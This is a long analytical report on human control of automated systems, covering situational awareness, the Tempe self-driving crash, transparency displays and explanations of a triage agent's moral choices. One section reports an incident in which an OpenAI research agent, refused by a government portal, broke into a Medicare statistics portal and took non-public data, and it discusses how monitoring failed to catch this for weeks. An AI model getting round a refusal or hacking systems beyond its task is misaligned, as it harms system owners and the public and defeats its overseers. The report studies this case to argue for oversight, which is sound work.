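Most research on situational awareness uses an account by Mica Endsley, an American engineer who developed it for pilots. Slides from her company, SA Technologies, divide awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. The physician perceives that one bed is empty and that two severely ill men are waiting. She comprehends that neither man can safely go to the ward, so whoever doesn't get the bed is in danger. She projects from the past hour's arrivals that another severe case will come before a second bed becomes free.

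A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to SA Technologies, the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they could read the number but misunderstood it, because its meaning depended on the autopilot's mode.

To measure awareness, Endsley freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions such as how many beds are empty, which patient is getting worse and who will need intensive care next. She then compares the answers with the simulator's record. An advantage of this method is that the score doesn't depend on how well informed the operator feels. But the method partly tests memory, and a physician who has forgotten the number of beds but could find it at a glance may still be aware of the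 situation. The experimenter also chooses the questions, so a physician could get full marks even if none of them asked whether the agent's last assignment involved a moral choice.

### Why watching is harder than doing

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation erodes awareness. She wrote about industrial plants, but her argument fits the hospital well. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to a person, including the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at this job. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display where very little happens.

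Besides getting bored, a physician who only supervises the agent loses track of the ward. When she assigns the beds herself, she has to look up how many remain and guess who will arrive next, so each decision updates what she knows. If the agent assigns them, she doesn't have to do this, and her knowledge goes out of date even if she never leaves the screen. When something goes wrong, she must catch up before she can act sensibly. She is also out of practice, and she takes over just when an unusual situation calls for more skill than normal.

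Bainbridge's last irony bears most directly on moral control. If an organisation installed the machine because it decides faster or better than people do, a person can't check its decisions by remaking each one herself. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the machine gives an intensive-care bed to one of two severely ill men, the result will look acceptable whichever man it chooses.

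Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this account in 1995. They gave people a navigation task, automated it with an expert system, a program that applies rules modelled on a specialist's knowledge, and varied how much control people kept over the decisions. Then the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves. Poor awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They considered several possible causes, including lapses of vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving it.

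If they are right, a hospital has to leave the physician some of the deciding, because telling her to concentrate or giving her more breaks won't solve the problem. The result concerns the speed of decisions in a laboratory navigation task, so it is a guess that moral judgement suffers in the same way. The guess seems reasonable, since judging whether an assignment is fair also requires working out what the alternatives were.

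Automation doesn't always reduce awareness, as a later experiment found. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and tested thirty people with different parts automated. When the automation failed, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the task themselves. But they were more aware of the situation when the computer selected the option, perhaps because they had more time to look around. This is awkward for moral control, because the physician has most reason to keep the selection for herself. If an agent picked the patient, she might know more about the ward but would no longer make the choices there.

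### How long it takes to take over

The best evidence on how quickly people can return to a task comes from research on automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies in which drivers had to take control back from an automated vehicle. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, and longer if they had a handheld device or were doing something else that occupied their eyes.

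At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres per second, so it covers 90 metres in the 2.7 seconds before the driver responds. If she then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she needs another 33.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 79 metres to stop. She therefore needs a warning at least 169 metres before a stationary obstacle to avoid hitting it, or about five seconds ahead at that speed.

Even this average is optimistic as a safety limit, because many drivers will be slower. Take-over time also usually ends when the driver first steers or brakes. By then she has regained some operational control, but her awareness may take longer to return, so she may not know whether a lorry is close behind her or whether the next lane is free.

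### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the recorded data to work out what the system detected and when. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg.

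| Seconds before impact | What the driving system registered | What the driver heard |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches back and forth between vehicle and unknown object | Nothing |
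| 2.6 | The classification changes to bicycle | Nothing |
| 1.5 | An unknown object is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it | Nothing |
| 1.2 | A bicycle is fully in the car's path, steering around it is no longer possible, and the system holds off braking for one second | Nothing |
| 0.2 | The collision course remains, and the system begins a gradual slowdown | An alert |

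The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car covered less than four metres in that time. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. About nineteen minutes earlier, the driver had taken three seconds to respond to an alert that the system was disengaging. At the speed of the crash, the car would travel about sixty metres in three seconds. On that evidence, the driver needed about fifteen times as much warning.

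The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay before the alert because it was concerned about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

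The driver's inattention contributed to the crash, as did the failure to warn. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and did so again six seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

But the NTSB also called such distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars and rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras. The drive had lasted almost 39 minutes on public roads, along a route that Uber's fleet had covered about 50,000 times, and Bainbridge would not have expected anyone to stay attentive under those conditions.

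An earlier alert might have helped even a distracted driver. Nearly four seconds before the impact, when the car was about 74 metres away, the system had no basis for reporting a pedestrian, but its changing classifications were a sign that it could not tell what was in the road. If it had alerted the driver then and she had again needed three seconds, she would have had around 14 metres left for braking, enough to slow the car but not to stop it. But a system that sounded an alert for every object it failed to identify might have done so all evening, until she learned to ignore it. The next section discusses what a machine should display about its own uncertainty.

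Automatic braking would probably have helped Herzberg more, because an informed person is a poor safeguard when a decision allows only a second or two. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with twenty variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The factory warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, less than the three seconds the driver had needed earlier. But the factory automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in seventeen variations and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

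Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that a driver who suddenly has to take over a difficult situation is in Elish's moral crumple zone, because she was never really in control. They distinguish real-time control, which a person exercises when the moral problem arises, from prior control, which comes beforehand. Deciding beforehand gives her time to think that she may not have in real time, but she has to guess at facts she would know later. They recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

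Uber made a moral decision before the Tempe crash when it designed its system to wait one second before emergency braking, and not to brake at full force merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe. This reduced the danger from needless emergency stops but increased the danger to anyone who was really in the way. Even with her eyes on the road, the driver could not have reconsidered that trade in 1.2 seconds, but Uber's engineers could have in the months before. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, includes designers and regulators among the people who can control a vehicle from a distance, and in this case only they had enough time to reconsider the decision.

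### Knowing that there is something to decide

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports a NATO research group's definition, which requires that people be able to make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence an AI-based system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. To make an informed choice, a person must understand the situation and the system well enough to predict what the system will do and what will follow. Sufficient time might be seconds for someone supervising a machine, or months for someone designing one.

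The definition sets a sensible standard, but it doesn't specify which choices a person must know about. The physician could meet all three of Endsley's levels and still mistake the last assignment for a routine one. She would then have no reason to intervene, because she wouldn't know she had a decision to make.

She also needs to know who is affected. An agent that considers only registered patients will present the decision as a choice between two men, although a woman in an approaching ambulance may have just as much at stake.

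Finally, she needs to know how long she can still change the decision. Until the porters move the younger man, she can give the bed to the older one by changing an entry on a screen. Once the younger man is in the bed, on a ventilator, she would have to take treatment away from him. Many people consider that harder to justify than not starting it, and even those who disagree would have to explain it to his family. A countdown to the move would help her decide before she is left with only that worse choice.

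One might object that such a display requires too much of the machine. The agent must recognise a moral choice before it can alert the physician to one, and that is a hard problem discussed later. And if it raised an alert for all sixteen patients, the alerts would not help her.

The hospital can avoid part of the difficulty by using an ordinary fact as the trigger. For example, the physician could instruct the agent to hold the last intensive-care bed until she has looked at the candidates. The agent then only has to count beds. This prior control creates an opportunity for real-time control, and it makes her decide something herself, as Endsley and Kiris's result suggests she should. The rule would sometimes interrupt her for an easy case, and it would miss moral choices that don't involve scarcity, such as sending a frail patient home to an empty house. Someone would have to think of those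 separately.

### An agent that nobody was watching

A safety driver at least sits in the car, but people who run software agents may have nothing in front of them to watch. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Australian time (late morning on 18 June in California), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

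OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began looking only after its agents had hacked another technology firm, Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. It emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 29 days after recording the incident. The agency's staff first noticed the email the next afternoon.

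The direct harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The agent was also an unreleased model under evaluation, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use do such things. But nobody at OpenAI had reached even the first of Endsley's levels, which shows how completely a person can lack awareness of a machine she is responsible for.

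When the portal refused a request, the agent could have reported that the data were unavailable or looked for a way around the refusal. This moral question was easy, unlike the one about the last bed. Almost anyone at OpenAI could have answered it correctly if they had been told that the agent was facing it.

Awareness would also have been useful after the breach. The NATO definition covers future effects as well as immediate ones. By the end of that morning in June, it was too late to keep the agent out of the portal, but the weakness it had used may have remained open to other intruders. The people who could fix it had not found it themselves, and 83 days passed before OpenAI told them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*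 (2026). The people who need to know what a machine is doing therefore include some who never chose to use it.

Bainbridge's operator had one plant to watch, but no staff could watch billions of runs, so they depend on software to select the few they need to see. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in training as they run, and that an alarm goes off if a model interacts with the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the monitoring had allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours.

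That is far better than 83 days, but the second hack had still happened. To prevent it, someone would have needed a warning early enough to stop the agent before it acted. An alarm that responds to what an agent has already done on the internet can't give that warning. The alarm would have to respond to what the agent is about to do, so the agent's plan must be available for inspection.

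## Which of its internal states should a machine show?

A machine could show many internal states besides its plan, but the person watching has little time to look at them. A physician with sixteen patients in the queue can use only the states that might change what she does next.

A review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, distinguishes two nearly opposite senses of "transparency". In the first, a remote-controlled robot is transparent if its operator can forget it is there and feel as if she were handling objects directly. In the second, a machine is transparent if its operator can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Moral control depends on the second kind of transparency, because a physician who forgets that an agent is acting between her and her patients cannot question its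 choices.

### What a person could do with each state

Here are seven states that the triage agent could show, with examples.

| Internal state | What the agent might show | What the physician could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Current goal | Save as many patients as possible | Notice that she had asked for something else |
| Picture of the surroundings | One intensive-care bed free, older man recorded as unfit | Correct the record before the agent relies on it |
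| Plan | Younger man goes to intensive care in four minutes | Change the assignment while that is still easy |
| Confidence | The two men's chances of survival are too close to separate | Examine both men herself |
| Mode | Assigning beds without waiting for approval | Realise that the bed will not stay empty until she acts |
| Known limits | No information about ambulances on their way | Telephone the dispatcher |
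| Moral rule in force | Younger before older | Stand by the rule or replace it |

The last row matters most for moral control because the physician cannot otherwise tell when the agent is acting without an instruction. If the agent displayed the rule behind each assignment and its source, she could tell her own instruction from a default that the manufacturer chose. For the two men, the display might read "No instruction applies, using default: younger first". She would then know that there is a moral choice to make and that nobody on the ward has made it.

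Such a display works only if the agent has a rule to show. An agent that learned its ranking from old admission records may not have one. If it favors married patients, a label reading "younger first" would hide that preference. This report later discusses whether a machine's account of its decisions matches what drives them.

Some useful facts about a machine don't need space on the screen, because they rarely change. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a report for the Australian defence department, describes a scheme by a researcher named Lyons that includes several of these. An operator should know what the robot is for, whether it may ever override a human order, and how it gathers information. If she knows that it locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors, she can discount its judgement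 when someone has tampered with the sensors. A physician could learn facts like these before her first shift. The plan, the machine's confidence and the rule in force can differ from one patient to the next, so she needs to see them as she works.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

The best-known scheme for organising such displays comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort the information into three levels that correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection:

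- Level 1 is what the agent is doing, which includes its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is why it is doing this, which includes its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, which includes the likely consequences, the chance of success and how uncertain these predictions are.

At level 1, the agent would show that it is about to assign the last bed to the younger man. At level 2, it would show that neither man can safely go to the ward and that it ranked age above fitness. At level 3, it would show each man's chance of survival with and without the bed, and that it expects another severe case within the hour.

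The model is also based partly on the "beliefs, desires, intentions" framework, which describes agents by what they take to be true, what they are trying to achieve and what they have decided to do. If an agent's program stores these as separate records, a designer can display them with little further work. A neural network has no such records, so someone has to work out what to display.

Endsley's levels build on each other, since it is hard to foresee what will happen in a situation you don't understand. But Chen and colleagues point out that a display can leave a level out. In an emergency, an operator may need to know only the agent's proposed action and its expected result. Such a display would have suited the safety driver in Tempe, who had no time to study the car's reasoning. It suits moral control less well. If the physician reads only that the younger man is going to intensive care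 and will probably survive, nothing looks wrong. She might object to the ranking of age above fitness, but that is at level 2, which this display leaves out.

Chen and colleagues stress that transparency need not increase people's trust in an agent. They want people to use an agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so a display that reveals frequent errors should make people trust the agent less. People can fail by accepting a bad suggestion, rejecting a good one, or noticing that a suggestion is bad but replacing it with another mistake.

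That is a sensible aim, but it assumes someone can say when the agent is right. This is possible when the agent has misread a patient's age, but not when the choice is between age and fitness.

### Testing the levels

The central experiment on the model is Mercado and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through military missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest display showed only the basic plan, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest added its predictions and how uncertain they were.

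With each display, the agent's advice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. A participant who always took the advice would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions. Participants performed best with the fullest display, which made them better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. They also trusted the agent more and found it easier to use. Their workload did not increase, and they took no longer to respond.

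The participants could beat the agent because they knew something that its plan did not reflect, and seeing more of its reasoning and predictions apparently helped them notice this. The result is useful for moral control because the physician is in a similar position when she knows that another hospital has just offered to take the older man, or that she would never let marital status count. But each mission had a correct answer, so the result doesn't show that people get better at judging reasons when no answer is correct.

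The fullest display added predictions and uncertainty together, so the experiment did not show which of them helped. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe a replication by Stowers and colleagues that separated the two by adding uncertainty last. Participants again did best with the most information. But they took longer to respond as the display showed more, and Bhaskara notes that they rated the agent as less usable when it showed its uncertainty. People can evidently make better decisions with a display they like less, so a hospital that chose the display its physicians preferred might choose the wrong one.

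In a related experiment, showing a robot's uncertainty did not improve people's understanding of its reasons or their ability to foresee what it would do. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, which carried a squad's supplies. The simplest display showed where the robot was going and its estimate of what its human teammates were doing. Fuller versions added the main reason for its current action, then its predictions, and finally its uncertainty. Participants did better on both measures when they saw the robot's predictions as well as its main reason. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

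This may be because participants in the planning experiments had to accept or reject each plan, so they could act on a warning that the agent was unsure. People who are only monitoring a robot have no decision to make with that warning. If so, the triage agent should report its confidence when it needs the physician to choose, and leave it out otherwise.

### Displays help most when there is something to decide

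The review by van de Merwe and colleagues supports a version of this idea. They screened more than 1,500 articles, found 17 experiments that met their criteria, and grouped them by what participants had to do.

In six experiments, people responded to an agent's proposals. With more transparency, they generally became better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, and their workload did not rise. In five others, people supervised a machine and could take over. The results were moderately positive, with some gains in awareness and performance. In the remaining six, people only monitored a machine. The reviewers found no clear relationship with transparency in these studies, partly because participants had so little to do that most of the studies did not measure their performance.

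The evidence that displays help is weakest for people who only watch a machine, as a physician might watch the overnight agent. Giving her a better view of the agent's states may not help much if her job stays the same. If the agent has to hold the last bed until she has looked at the candidates, she is responding to a proposal, the kind of task where displays have helped most.

Where the information appears also seems to matter. The review includes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. In two of them, automation ran individual components, and the operators' usual screens showed its activity beside each component. The operators also had some other aids. Their workload fell, and they noticed more faults and responded to them faster. In the third, one agent ran the whole plant and reported its activities on separate displays.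 The operators were no more aware of the situation with these displays than without them, and they detected fewer problems.

The third experiment changed both the kind of agent and the place where the information appeared, so no one can tell which change made the difference. The reviewers suspect that the operators struggled to follow the plant and the agent at once, and that the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant. So a hospital should probably show the agent's reason beside the patient's name rather than in a separate window.

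These studies provide limited evidence. Twelve of the 17 used people who were not experts in the task, often students, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. More than half concerned military tasks. The reviewers selected studies that measured awareness, workload or performance, so the review does not establish whether transparent machines act more in line with their users' moral reasons.

### Watching a robot choose, and rehearsing its choices

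A physical robot raises a further problem because it acts continuously and an onlooker sees only its movements. A robot that halts in a hospital corridor may be avoiding an obstacle, waiting for someone to pass or running out of power. These look alike from outside but call for different responses. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson built a display that shows in real time how a robot selects its actions, so that an observer can connect each movement with the step that produced it. Charisi and colleagues cite early results from this work suggesting that such a display can help people understand the robot more accurately.

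Accurately understanding a robot helps even someone who can't intervene. A visitor who knows that the robot has stopped to let her pass will not try to push it aside. But a live display shows a choice as the robot makes it, which is often too late for anyone to reconsider it.

Charisi and colleagues suggest a way to examine a robot's choices before it acts. Some experimental robots run an internal simulation of each possible action's consequences, and a part of the program called an ethical governor uses the results to determine which actions are acceptable. The designers could let the user run that simulation herself. She would describe a situation, ask what the robot would do, and watch the scenario play out on a laptop or tablet.

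The physician could use a tool like this before her shift. She types "youngest first", runs the case of the two men, and sees the last bed go to the 45-year-old. She then tries two patients born a month apart and finds that the agent chooses between them on that month alone. She can add a rule that small differences in age do not count before its absence harms a patient. This is the prior control that van Diggelen and colleagues recommend, with some of the detail that people normally get only in real time. It works only for the cases she thinks to try, so the hospital might add others from its own records.

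### Showing different things to different people

People other than the physician also have a claim to see the agent's internal states. Charisi and colleagues ask what has to be transparent to whom, and their answers differ considerably depending on the person.

A user mainly needs to know how the machine will behave and, where she has a choice, how to set its priorities. A care robot might let its owner choose between more and less privacy, or offer a few ready-made settings. Many people would leave the default in place, so Charisi and colleagues want the robot to guide them by describing what would happen under each option. The law might fix these settings for a driverless car, but anyone who may have to take over still needs to know how the car would act. Charisi and colleagues think it unwise to let users discover a machine's ethics by trial and error, and they doubt users would put up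 with laborious training.

Regulators have to check a machine's ethics against a standard before anyone uses the machine. This would be easier if manufacturers wrote the ethical rules in a common, readable code, stored in the machine and protected against hackers. Lawyers and expert witnesses need to know how the machine reasons from those rules to a decision, though manufacturers may want to keep that reasoning a trade secret. The public needs to know enough to decide which machines it wants.

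A machine's internal states will have changed by the time anyone investigates an accident, so investigators need a record of them. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka therefore proposed an "ethical black box" in 2017, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. As Charisi and colleagues describe it, the box would store all relevant data about the robot, including the successive states of its ethical governor. An investigator could then review the moments before an accident to find out why the robot made the wrong decision. If the robot simulates its options before acting, the investigator could also replay what it predicted for the options it rejected.

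In the triage case, the box might show that at 23:40 the agent had two candidates for one bed and had recorded the older man as fit. It might also show that no instruction from the physician settled the case, and that the agent then applied the manufacturer's default. The hospital would then know that the physician had not chosen the rule. Without the recording, the hospital would have only the bed assignment and the physician's account.

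Investigators of the Tempe crash had something like the non-moral part of this record. But a recorder in the car could show only that the delay before emergency braking was active, not who at Uber had approved it or what they knew about its dangers. To meet the tracing condition, investigators would also need the company's design records.

An ethical black box is easier to specify for a governor that follows written rules than for a system that learned its ethics from examples. For the governor, the box can store which rule blocked which action, but for the learned system it might store millions of numbers that nobody can read as a moral judgement. Charisi and colleagues leave open what data the box should store, how often, and how far back the data should go. They argue that each industry needs a common standard, as aviation has, and that one should be mandatory for driverless cars.

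The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has since published a transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, which grades a system separately for different audiences. Separate grades make sense because a design can serve investigators well and users badly. For example, a triage agent might log every calculation but show the physician only a bed filling up. A single overall grade might make the agent look acceptable, although the physician could do nothing with the logs until the patient had been harmed.

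### The costs of showing more

Extra information can undo a display's benefits. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report an experiment in which participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while handling several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third saw the reason and how old the information was, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

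Seeing the reason made participants less complacent and improved their choice of route, without increasing the workload they reported. Participants who also saw the age of the information did about as badly as those who saw no reason. The age of a fog report is relevant because fog may lift within an hour, but participants had to work out what it implied while doing other things, and the researchers think many found it ambiguous. The triage display might therefore say "Fitness last checked six hours ago, check again" instead of showing only a time stamp.

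In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Showing the agent's reasoning no longer helped overall, and it seemed to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. So a display that works for a physician who knows little about the ward may not work for one who knows it well, and two physicians with the same knowledge may react to it differently.

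According to *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, long descriptions of decisions and complicated animations may increase people's mental load, but information that spares them from guessing can reduce it.

The problem is worst for software agents that run in large numbers. Suppose the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had displayed its goal (get spending data), its situation (the portal rejected the request) and its plan (look for a way around the rejection). Any employee who read those three lines could have stopped it. But with billions of runs, another program would have to select the plans worth reading, and the employees would then depend on how well that program identifies warning signs.

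A display can also make people feel better informed than they are. In the convoy experiment, participants who saw no reasons, or reasons with ages attached, were more complacent than the others and reported more trust in the agent. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention an experiment in which airline pilots checked an agent's proposed diversions less often when it showed them more information. The pilots may have relied on the agent too much, or they may have already had the information they needed from the display. In another study, a more transparent display improved people's answers to questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness, so a physician's sense of how well she understands the agent is a poor test of the display.

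An ethical black box also reduces privacy. In a hospital, it would hold patients' medical details and, if the agent uses them, their marital status and profession. It would also record the physician. Lyons's scheme, as Bhaskara describes it, goes further by having the robot monitor whether its user is tired or distressed so that it can warn her or take over. A log showing that a reason was on the physician's screen while she was exhausted could protect her after a bad decision or help the hospital blame her. Before installing the box, the hospital should decide who may read the log.

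Finally, a display may suit the people who built the machine better than the people who use it. Chen and colleagues note that people interpret a kind of display more efficiently when they are used to it. They recommend showing abstract quantities as visible features, such as the size of an icon or the thickness of a line, so that they are quick to read. This works well for time, distance or the number of free beds. It is less clear how to show a moral claim this way, such as the claim that a younger patient comes first.

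An engineer who sees priority scores of 0.71 and 0.68 knows which calculation produced them and can change it. The physician can't use them until the designer translates them into a sentence such as "age counted for more than fitness" and puts a control for the ranking beside it. To do this, the designer has to decide which parts of the calculation a physician would recognise as reasons.

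## What makes an explanation of a moral decision understandable?

A designer who turns an agent's calculation into a sentence for the physician has to know what people want when they ask why something happened. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications on this question from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He thought most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is. He argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help everyone else.

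His most important finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they expected. Philosophers call this expected alternative the foil, and the right answer depends on it. If you ask why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if you expected her to leave it shut, but not if you expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot was an equally good reason to do that.

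People also want only a few causes. The complete history of any event goes back indefinitely, so they pick out one or two and ignore the rest. A foil makes this easier, because the answer only has to mention what made the difference between it and what happened. People also expect an answer to fit what they already know, as it would in a conversation. Miller adds that probabilities satisfy people less than causes do. A physician who learns that 90 per cent of patients like this one go to the ward still doesn't know why this patient did.

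### Causes and justifications

People who ask "why" can also want different kinds of answer. Miller borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of planets and ball bearings. Both are round, but physics explains the shape of planets, while ball bearings are round because their designer had a reason to make them so. A physician who asks about the last bed could get either kind of answer. "His score was higher" describes how the decision came about, while "You asked for younger patients to come first" gives her a reason she can agree or disagree with.

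A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, whether or not the decision was made for those reasons. "Younger patients have more years of life to gain" is a respectable argument for giving the younger man the bed, even if the agent chose him because he is married.

An explanation would serve the physician best if it named what produced the agent's decision and put it in terms she can assess as a reason. She can't correct the agent with only a justification or answer the family's questions with only a score. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues recommend "reason explanations" for people in the position of Herbert, their fictional hiring manager.

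Miller suggests that a convincing explanation may sometimes be better than the true cause if the aim is to win a person's trust. Winning trust is a bad aim when the person will have to answer for the decision. If a convincing story leads the physician to accept an assignment she would otherwise have rejected, she has lost moral control of the decision.

### A severe case that goes to the ward

The triage study by van der Waa and colleagues used a rule simple enough to work through by hand. Participants first answered four questions about whether to give priority by age (over or under 60), profession (medical or not), gender, and family situation (with or without children). They could also answer "no priority".

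The agent then gives each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. For each priority the participant has stated, it adds 0.25 if the patient matches that priority and subtracts 0.25 if not. "No priority" leaves the score unchanged. A patient with 2.5 points or more goes to intensive care, one with at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 goes to the ward, and one with less than 1.5 goes home.

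Suppose the physician gives priority to patients under 60, medical staff, women and parents. Two patients arrive. One is a 68-year-old carpenter with severe symptoms and no children. The other is a 35-year-old nurse with average symptoms and two children.

| | Carpenter | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 3 | 2 |
| Under 60 first | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Medical staff first | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Women first | −0.25 | +0.25 |
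| Parents first | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Care | Ward | Intensive care |

The carpenter is more seriously ill, but the nurse gets the better care because the physician's priorities favor her by two points, while the symptoms favor him by only one.

The physician probably did not mean this to happen. Each of her answers sounds like a way to choose between two patients who are otherwise alike. But the researchers asked her only which group she favoured, not by how much, and set the 0.25 themselves. The thresholds, as van der Waa and colleagues write them out, also do not depend on how many beds are free. The rule therefore turns her preference between patients into a penalty on the carpenter, who would go to the ward even if intensive care were empty and nobody else were waiting.

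The researchers deliberately kept the rule simple for an experiment. A more sophisticated agent could contain the same mistake somewhere harder to find.

### Five explanations of one decision

Van der Waa and colleagues discuss confidence statements, feature attributions and contrastive explanations. An agent could also explain a decision by the values it served or by its expected consequences. In the carpenter examples that follow, the acceptance count and the survival figures are invented, and the rest follows from the rule. These five kinds of explanation might look like this.

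| Explanation | What it contains | For the carpenter |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence statement | How sure the agent is, or how often it was right in similar cases | "Physicians accepted 47 of the last 50 assignments like this one." |
| Feature attribution | Which inputs counted for or against the decision, and how much | "For intensive care: severe symptoms 3. Against: age 0.25, profession 0.25, gender 0.25, no children 0.25." |
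| Contrastive explanation | Why the agent chose this option rather than another | "Ward rather than intensive care, because your four priorities took off 1 point. His symptoms alone would have qualified him." |
| Explanation by values | Which values or priorities the decision served | "You gave priority to patients under 60, medical staff, women and parents." |
| Explanation by consequences | What the agent expects to follow from each option | "Chance of survival: 55 per cent on the ward, 80 per cent in intensive care." |

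The physician can't learn from the confidence statement why the carpenter went to the ward. It is also unclear what being right would mean for a moral choice. The only record of success may be that nobody objected, and the 47 physicians may not have noticed what they were accepting.

The feature attribution contains nearly all the numbers but is easy to misread. On a bar chart, the bar for symptoms would be twelve times as long as any other and would point towards intensive care. The physician could reasonably conclude that severity had dominated the decision, since the chart doesn't show the threshold of 2.5. A designer could make an equally accurate chart by measuring the carpenter's symptoms against an average patient's. The bar for symptoms would then shrink to 1 point, exactly as long as the bars for the four priorities combined.

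Van der Waa and colleagues warn that people interpret such feature lists differently, and that the lists don't show why a feature mattered. These lists are good for catching an input that shouldn't be there, such as marital status.

The contrastive explanation is the only one in which the agent tells her outright that her own priorities outweighed severity. It also gives a single cause by treating the four priorities as one. If the agent had to name just one of them, its choice would be arbitrary because they all count the same. An explanation such as "Because he has no children" would then be true in a sense but misleading.

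But the agent has to address the contrast she has in mind. If it thinks she is asking why the carpenter went to the ward rather than home, the correct answer is "because his symptoms are severe". With average symptoms and the same four marks against him, he would have scored 1.0 and gone home. So a true contrastive explanation could leave her believing that severity had determined the decision.

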